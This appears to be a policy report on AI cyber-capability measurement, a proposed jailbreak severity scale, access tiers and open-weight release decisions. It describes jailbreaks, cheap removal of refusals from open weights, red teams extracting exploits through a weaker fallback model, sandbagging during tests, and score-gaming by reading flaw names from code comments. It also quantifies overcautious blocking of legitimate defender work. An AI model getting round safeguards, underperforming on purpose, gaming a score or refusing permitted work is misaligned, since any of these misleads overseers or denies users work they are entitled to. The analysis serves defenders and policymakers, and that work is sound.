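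The score of nine out of nine is almost no evidence of performance on real software, because the program was a single artificial target and the researchers had improved the harness against the same nine flaws over five versions. They also tested only one size of model, so the experiment cannot show how much a larger one would manage without help. The best evidence that harnesses matter for stronger models comes from a separate study they cite, in which one model's success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

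The second experiment could support restricting models, because the harness took months of work and expert knowledge, and an ordinary criminal without either would be left with a small model that finds almost nothing. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but they reply that organised groups and states have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once someone publishes it. Their reply is fairly strong, because criminals can also buy a harness. The seller known as Trim was already offering a finished attack tool built on jailbroken Claude.

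Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever builds a harness should have to assess what the model and harness can do together, because they control the combined system and can foresee its effects. EU law has no clear category for this role. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute. The duty would fall on testers, integrators and buyers who rely on capability figures. Riegler and colleagues concede that criminals would ignore it, so it could improve the evidence for restrictions but could not replace them.

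### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test can miss abilities that a better prompt, harness or budget would bring out, so its score is only a lower bound. If *H* is the set of harnesses the testers tried and *A* is the larger set available to attackers, then:

best result over *H* ≤ best result over *A*

The same reasoning applies to prompts, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and token use, which AISI capped on its cyber ranges. Riegler and colleagues add that a model may also strategically underperform during testing.

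The inequality holds only if the scoring is correct. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' system read the names of the flaws from comments in the source code and reported a perfect score. An AI judge that counts refusals as successes also inflates the result. Bad scoring can therefore make a published figure too high, while anything the testers missed can make it too low, and the two errors may not cancel out.

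Uplift is harder still to measure, because it is a difference:

*uplift* = best result with the model − best result with other available tools

The measured uplift is the difference between two lower bounds, so it is not itself a lower bound. If testers spend a month on the new model and an afternoon on the older tools, they will probably overstate the uplift. If they already know which flaw to look for and point an older model at it, they will understate the uplift.

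Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish capability figures as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions. They acknowledge that this argument favours restricting access. A developer that cannot tell how much more capability others will get out of its model has reason to be careful about who can use it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has long had a common scale for grading flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a plan for an equivalent for jailbreaks, to be drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two days later Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

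An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools do the same; a zero ends the scoring |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types it works on | One technique works on many | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores zero |
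| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. If only an expert prompter can reproduce a jailbreak, but the work it produces would impress a professional hacker, the jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

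The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each point also multiplies the danger, as with logarithms. A jailbreak that is several times more useful and several times easier to obtain is then many times more dangerous. But if a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing, the product should be zero however widely it has spread, whereas a sum could still include points for being easy and public. The rule that scoring ends when there is no capability gain prevents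 this.

An assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another. This rule makes it harder for a developer to downgrade an embarrassing finding at the end. But the developer can still give capability gain a low score at the start, and a zero there makes the other axes irrelevant. The comparison with existing tools, which that score depends on, therefore most needs outside checking.

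Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component used by a vast number of programs. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. Breadth might still have been zero if the technique found only this flaw, and the other two scores would have depended on how hard the technique was to use and obtain. The assessor could then have raised the resulting level, because a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

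If a jailbroken model produces the same output today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Scoring stops and the finding falls to CJS-0. The rule against lowering a level does not prevent this, since assessors measure each finding against the tools available at the time.

How serious the jailbreak behind the June suspension looks also depends on the baseline. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same work. Several, including Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, also found the vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. If those tests were fair, the capability gain over the weaker models was about zero. According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft requires the comparison tool to reach an equivalent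 result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert input. These conditions guard against unequal comparisons that would distort the measured uplift.

The case for a moving baseline is that severity should guide action. If a provider blocks a task that free tools already perform, it takes a useful assistant away from defenders without hindering attackers. If a scale kept Log4Shell at its 2021 level, security teams would pursue a problem that a jailbreak no longer makes worse.

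One objection to measuring capability gain against existing models is that each new model raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every release cuts the time an attacker needs for a task by a fifth. A jailbreak of each new model might get only a low score for capability gain, yet after ten releases the task would take 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original time, making attackers about nine times faster. A developer's older models also count towards the baseline, so a developer can lower the score for a jailbreak of its next model by releasing a capable one first.

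This objection matters less when no one can withdraw the tools that make up the baseline. Downloaded open-weight models will stay available, and they are already capable. The three that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused and succeeded on 59–64% of the risky tasks whose results could be checked automatically. When such a model can already do what a jailbreak makes possible, a score of zero is fair, because closing the jailbreak would not take the capability away from anyone.

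A score of zero is misleading when only hosted models can do the task. Each provider can point to the others and conclude that its own jailbreak adds nothing, although together they could still deny attackers the capability. The provider with the weakest safeguards then sets the standard for everyone. A scale could avoid this by leaving hosted models out of the baseline if their providers could still block the task, or by reporting a second score against a baseline from a fixed date. The score with the moving baseline would show what to fix first, and the second score would show how much easier crime had become since that date.

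### Criticism and a second proposal

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but argues that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a far bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar gap, which is why US federal agencies recently stopped basing their repair deadlines on it. They now also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

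Resilient Cyber also objects to developers maintaining the scale by which others judge their models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation with its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author has a stake in the outcome as a founding member of the OWASP scoring project, but the developers have a conflict of interest too.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, later proposed a CVSS-style rating system, in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. Rival developers may therefore be converging on a common scale, but they would still control it.

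Neither proposal will be much use if two assessors give the same jailbreak different levels. Saebo and colleagues tested their own four-level score for this by giving three security experts detailed written guidelines. Any two experts chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether an answer was safe or risky. Anthropic's draft came with no such test, and its axes require harder judgements, such as what every other available tool can do. Since each CJS level is meant to be several times worse than the last, a one-level disagreement would be large.

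## Sorting models, uses and users into risk tiers

Developers use risk tiers to decide in advance who can get what from a model, whereas they use a severity scale to decide how to respond to a jailbreak that someone has already found. Anthropic and OpenAI sort models, uses and users into tiers. A model's measured capability determines whether it needs strict cyber safeguards, the type of use determines which requests those safeguards block, and vetting determines which users can have the block lifted. The EU also tiers models, but by the amount of computing used to train them.

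### Models tiered by capability

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two cyber thresholds. A model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if it can attack well-protected systems unaided, as GPT-6 Astra can. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. When Astra became its first Critical model, OpenAI isolated it more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored its use of tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

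The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber threshold for misuse, which a model reaches when it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. The company sets a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. Before general release of a model that reaches the full threshold, the company has to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

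These labels aren't comparable between companies, and they don't determine who gets access. In practice, the limits on use matter more. OpenAI gave Astra its top risk rating and released it broadly, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 its lower rating and withheld it. But the public can use only some of Astra's capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that general users can have it review code for security, while OpenAI blocks exploit creation.

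### Models tiered by training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A common approximation for the compute is:

*training compute* ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

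A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Under the one-third rule for modifiers, a company that trained this model further would become its provider only if it used more than about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is far more compute than anyone needs to make a model better at hacking. Training the same model on a billion tokens of worked attacks would take a company about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. Cyber skill can also improve after the main training run. GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of Astra, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Android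 Central gives 42.4% for Astra itself, but the figures come from separate launches, so the gap is approximate. Training compute also excludes the compute an attacker uses to run the model, and AISI found that models got further on its cyber ranges with more tokens.

Compute has an advantage over capability tests because developers can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to test, though it is a poor way to decide which ones can help criminals.

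### Uses tiered by who benefits

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use:

| Category | Reason for the category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do extreme harm | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Routine for professional testers, but imitates an attack | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
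| Low-risk dual use | Usually helps defence | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are so common in real attacks. High-risk work is legitimate only with the right permission, so Anthropic said in July that it would block this work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

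Searching for vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. A request can therefore become less risky when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's jailbreak scale has a similar moving baseline.

### A borderline request

Suppose the maintainer of an open-source library asked Fable 5 in July 2026 to look for security flaws in the code that opens image files. The work was low-risk if other models could find all the flaws in the code, but high-risk if there was one that only Fable could find. Nobody could know which was true until someone had found the flaws, so the classifier could only estimate the risk.

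The first-stage probe would probably flag the request and pass it to the second-stage classifier. That classifier might well block it, because only requests that looked clearly safe got through. The maintainer would then see a notice, and Anthropic would send the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. This suits the categories well, because anything Opus 4.8 finds is by definition something a widely available model can find. But the maintainer never learns about the flaw that only Fable could have found.

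Anthropic has since let Fable 5.1 handle such searches of source code itself. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) explains that exploit writing, penetration testing and work on compiled programs still went to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 remains the cyber fallback for Fable 5.2, the November version.

The hand-over sends the requests that look most dangerous to a model that is easier to attack. Paddo quotes Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 as an agent, in which the strongest attacker had 64% of its requests downgraded. Every successful attack came from a fallback answer, and none from the 2,826 answers that Fable itself gave. The comparison is not quite fair to the older model, which received the most suspicious requests. However, a red team from Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It got four by bringing in a second, weaker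 model.

### The safety margin as a choice of threshold

A classifier in effect gives each request a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls the extra strip of blocked requests a safety margin. A wider margin misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more legitimate work:

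*expected cost* = (harmful requests missed × harm per miss) + (legitimate requests blocked × loss per wrong block)

The figures below are invented. They assume that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful and that each wrong block does 1 unit of harm. The last three columns give the total harm under different assumptions about how much harm each missed harmful request does, with the lowest total in bold.

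| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 200 | A miss costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 999 | **10,999** | 40,999 | 400,999 |
| Small | 50 | 9,990 | 12,490 | **19,990** | 109,990 |
| Large | 10 | 49,950 | 50,450 | 51,950 | **69,950** |

Going from the small margin to the large one stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones. The change is worth making only if a missed harmful request does at least about 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked legitimate one. If a better classifier cut wrong blocks by 60% at every setting, the break-even ratio would fall to about 400.

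The harm from a miss and the loss from a wrong block are both hard to estimate. The harm from a miss is limited to the uplift the model provides, so it falls as other models catch up. The loss from a wrong block is small when Opus 4.8 can do the job nearly as well, but it can be large when a defender fails to find a flaw that an attacker later uses.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted the frustration so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. If the realistic alternative was not to release Fable 5 to the public, even a very wide margin could have left most users better off.

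### What wrong blocks have cost

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic Puts Mythos on a Leash*. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not an error rate, and it covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so the rate for security professionals was presumably much higher.

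Their complaints fit that. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, said that even asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, according to SC Media, though secure coding is first on Anthropic's list of benign uses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. Refusals are especially harmful during an attack. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and paddo notes that Hugging Face's responders ran into guardrails that could not tell defenders from attackers.

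The safeguards also interfere with work unrelated to security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, formal proofs and GPU programming, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened, which is better evidence that the gap is real than the standard errors of the scores. Paddo relies on those errors, about two points each, but they imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference, and the gap is less than twice that. Anthropic ran the test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the gap probably overstates how much the safeguards hinder users of the released model.

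The number of blocks has since fallen considerably. Anthropic reported 60% fewer wrong cyber blocks for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5. In early testing, it then recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These figures can't be combined into one overall reduction, because the first counts only wrong blocks and the second also includes correct ones.

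A fall in blocks can mean the classifier has become more accurate or the developer has narrowed the margin. Only the rate of missed harm can distinguish the two. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would point to better accuracy, but outsiders would need attack results for both versions to confirm the claim.

### Users tiered by vetting

A provider that knows who is asking can use a different threshold for each group of users. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm if it is and *L* the loss from blocking it if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile when:

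*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

If *H* is 1,000 times *L*, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose that 1% of anonymous users who ask for a certain exploit are criminals, but only 0.01% of vetted testers who ask for it are. The provider should then refuse the anonymous users' request and fulfill the same request from the testers.

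At first, Anthropic's only such distinction for its strongest model was between Fable for everyone and Mythos for selected partners. In October it introduced three vetted tiers. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, cover Mythos 5.2 as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
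| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

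Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic warns that even approved users should expect some wrong refusals.

The lowest tier partly makes up for classifier errors. Anthropic's July list classed incident response and malware analysis as benign. By October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* acknowledged that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and advised professionals whose work was blocked to apply for vetting. These defenders now have to identify themselves to do work that Anthropic had classed as benign.

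OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme had three levels in May 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how each level handles a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It still declines to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds a tool to do so. The printed request doesn't show that the user has the website owner's permission, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on OpenAI having vetted the right person.

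In August OpenAI reorganised this access within its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber guardrails that surround the model, and Daybreak Red offered the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios reported that in testing, ordinary Sol answered 1.5% of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, while Blue answered 2% and Red answered 95%. Removing the guardrails made almost no difference to such requests, presumably because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. A penetration tester therefore needs Red, though Blue may still help with simpler work.

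GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, initially for a select group of Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI plans to extend it to the rest. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This could limit the damage if an approved user makes a mistake, but it is less clear how much it would help against an intruder who sets the scope.

### Stolen and shared access

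A criminal who takes over a vetted account gets whatever its owner could get. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each user had a 1% chance a year of having their account taken over, independently of the others, an organisation with 75 users would have a 53% chance of at least one takeover a year (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). With 25 users it would be 22%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why the higher tiers have seat limits. An organisation that exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it complies.

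Both companies also require stronger account security. Since June, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant login protection. Anthropic requires the same for its two higher tiers and will extend it to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. From that date, Defense Access will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, which anyone who copies them can use. Applicants for the higher tiers must have background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. But organisations attest to many of these measures themselves, so a careless applicant could pass without meeting them.

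Vetted customers could also resell their access, as underground services already do with ordinary accounts. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for any work done for clients. A security firm can give clients a finished report, but the clients cannot prompt the model or see its raw answers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let them do so. Anthropic's own code scanner, Claude Security, similarly lets enterprise customers outside the vetting programme see Mythos 5.2's findings without direct access to the model.

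### Defenders who don't qualify

Large, established organisations can most easily produce the evidence that makes vetting reliable. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still get Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates and supplies recent evidence of its work. A new firm or a self-taught tester working alone cannot meet these conditions, however skilled. Individuals can get only Defense Access, and only on a paid plan.

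Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of their country's legal environment, the risk that someone could force them to hand over access, or their work for military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but they exclude some legitimate defenders for reasons those defenders cannot change.

Money is another barrier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the need for both approval and a large budget has widened the gap between rich and poor defenders. The companies have responded with subsidies. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to access, training and support for essential services. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and also began offering free scans to open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). The scans are probably the most useful of these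 for volunteer maintainers, who need to know about the flaws but may have no use for an unrestricted model.

Some critics object to private companies deciding who gets these tools. Justin Beals, who runs the compliance company Strike Graph, told Security Point Break that a controlled release was the right instinct but that outsiders should be able to verify how it works. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days with better evidence, but it also decides the new application.

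Vetting may not keep the strongest capabilities scarce for long. When Fable 5 launched in June, Martin Roesch of the security company Vectra AI predicted that open models would match it within six months. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag makes his prediction plausible.

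## Decisions before an open-weight release

Anthropic and OpenAI run their classifiers and vetted tiers on servers they control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer detect and stop misuse, improve a safeguard when someone finds a weakness in it, choose who uses the model, or withdraw it. The developer can publish a safer version later, but criminals can keep the old one. The decision to release is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent criminal use.

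Some outside control may remain after release because the strongest open models are very large. Vonk notes in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) launched in August 2026, needs data-centre hardware. Most criminals would have to rent that hardware, and the rental company could end the contract if it learned of a crime. But it may never learn of one, because it does not normally read the output of a customer's model.

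Before release, a developer can filter the training data, try to make the safeguards hard to remove, test how dangerous the model is without them, release it in stages, or keep the weights private.

### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned a dangerous skill, removing its refusals won't bring the skill out. The best evidence for filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone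 put in the prompt, so a search tool could supply what the filter had removed.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out, because much of the skill consists of programming, networking and debugging, which a developer wants its model to learn. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, nevertheless removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

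The filtering also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. How much this hinders an attacker depends on whether the model fails at random or fails the same tasks every time, which the overall score doesn't show. If it fails at random, a second try brings the success rate to about 96% (1 − 0.19²). If it fails the same tasks every time because it lacks the knowledge for them, retries won't help, and the filter may have removed something important.

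The filtering does not seem to have ruined the model for other uses. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast episode recorded soon after the launch, Lambert (2026) placed it third or fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, although users' first impressions were mixed. But anyone with the weights can train the missing material back in, and nobody has published a test of how much training that would take for hacking on a model of this size.

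Filtering by one developer also achieves less if another trains its model to be good at hacking, because attackers can choose the more capable model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

### Making safeguards hard to remove

Most developers of open-weight models rely on refusal training, which anyone with the weights can reverse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's assessment of the Z.ai model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this can be done. By Vonk's account, they altered the weights using about $4,400 worth of computing. The model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. The researchers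 estimated that a team with experience of the process could do the same for about $1,200.

These sums would deter some hobbyists but not an organised ransomware group. They also overstate the barrier, because only one person has to pay. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, free to download.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such alteration, usually by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for staying safe under them, but the published results have not held up well. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two such defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked durable in the original tests. They concluded that these defences are very hard to evaluate and easy to overstate. The difficulty is worse for open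 weights than for hosted models, because a hosted provider can respond to a new attack, while an open-weight developer has to settle on a defence before release and attackers can then work on the same weights indefinitely.

### Testing the model at its worst

If an attacker can remove the safeguards cheaply, the developer should decide whether to release the model based on what it can do without them. The developer should also account for further training, which an attacker could use to make the model better at hacking as well as less likely to refuse.

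OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, the researchers trained it on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that fell short of the company's High threshold in both areas. The researchers also found that gpt-oss would not substantially advance what people could already do with open-weight models. OpenAI counted both results in favour of release.

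This is the right test, but its result is only a lower bound on what attackers could get the model to do, since they may train it longer or better than the developer did. The baseline set by existing open models also changes over time, and GLM-5.3 has since raised it a good deal.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Meanwhile, it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

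Two weeks may be long enough to find a serious problem and call off a release, and a partner can use the time to check its own software. But it is too short to protect most potential victims, because someone has to write a fix for each flaw and every user then has to install it. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical. Software maintainers could hardly fix that many in two weeks. Anthropic's result also shows that the extra work on safeguards did not make them hard to remove.

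A delay can have a commercial purpose too. Moonshot held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for about two weeks, until 4 November. Florian Brand says on the podcast with Lambert that developers increasingly wait a few weeks before releasing a new model's weights, which makes them its only host during that time. An outsider judging such a delay therefore needs to know what the developer tested and whether any result would have stopped the release.

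Withholding the weights altogether gives defenders more time. Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 and, according to Fasano and colleagues, used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted less than five months, until the weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model on some tests, became public. Withholding weights can delay criminals only until another developer releases an equivalent model, so the benefit depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

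### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI published its estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It tested two candidates for the most capable open-weight model in hacking, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It then found the earliest closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates. Each model had five attempts at each narrow task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

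GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the narrow tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November, just under seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's hacking ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6.

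The open models were much cheaper to run at the developers' list prices:

| Cost | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

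An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with tasks V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with tasks beyond its ability. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading hacking models even when it came out.

AISI lists several reasons for caution about its estimate. It did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the lag may be shorter than estimated. It has only a few cyber ranges, which makes the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one. When a model stalls on a range, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI also measured the lag behind models released before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and warned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open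 models would make a similar jump as quickly.

A later test suggests that how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on the task. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of its weights. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, a lag of about five months. It completed the whole attack once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which sets 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on about 20 tasks.

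Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so the testers did not need to remove them to learn what a criminal could do with the model.

### The assessments of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 closed much of the remaining gap in exploit writing. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. These results are too close to show which model is better. The difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points if every attempt were independent, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the attempts all come from the same 41 tasks.

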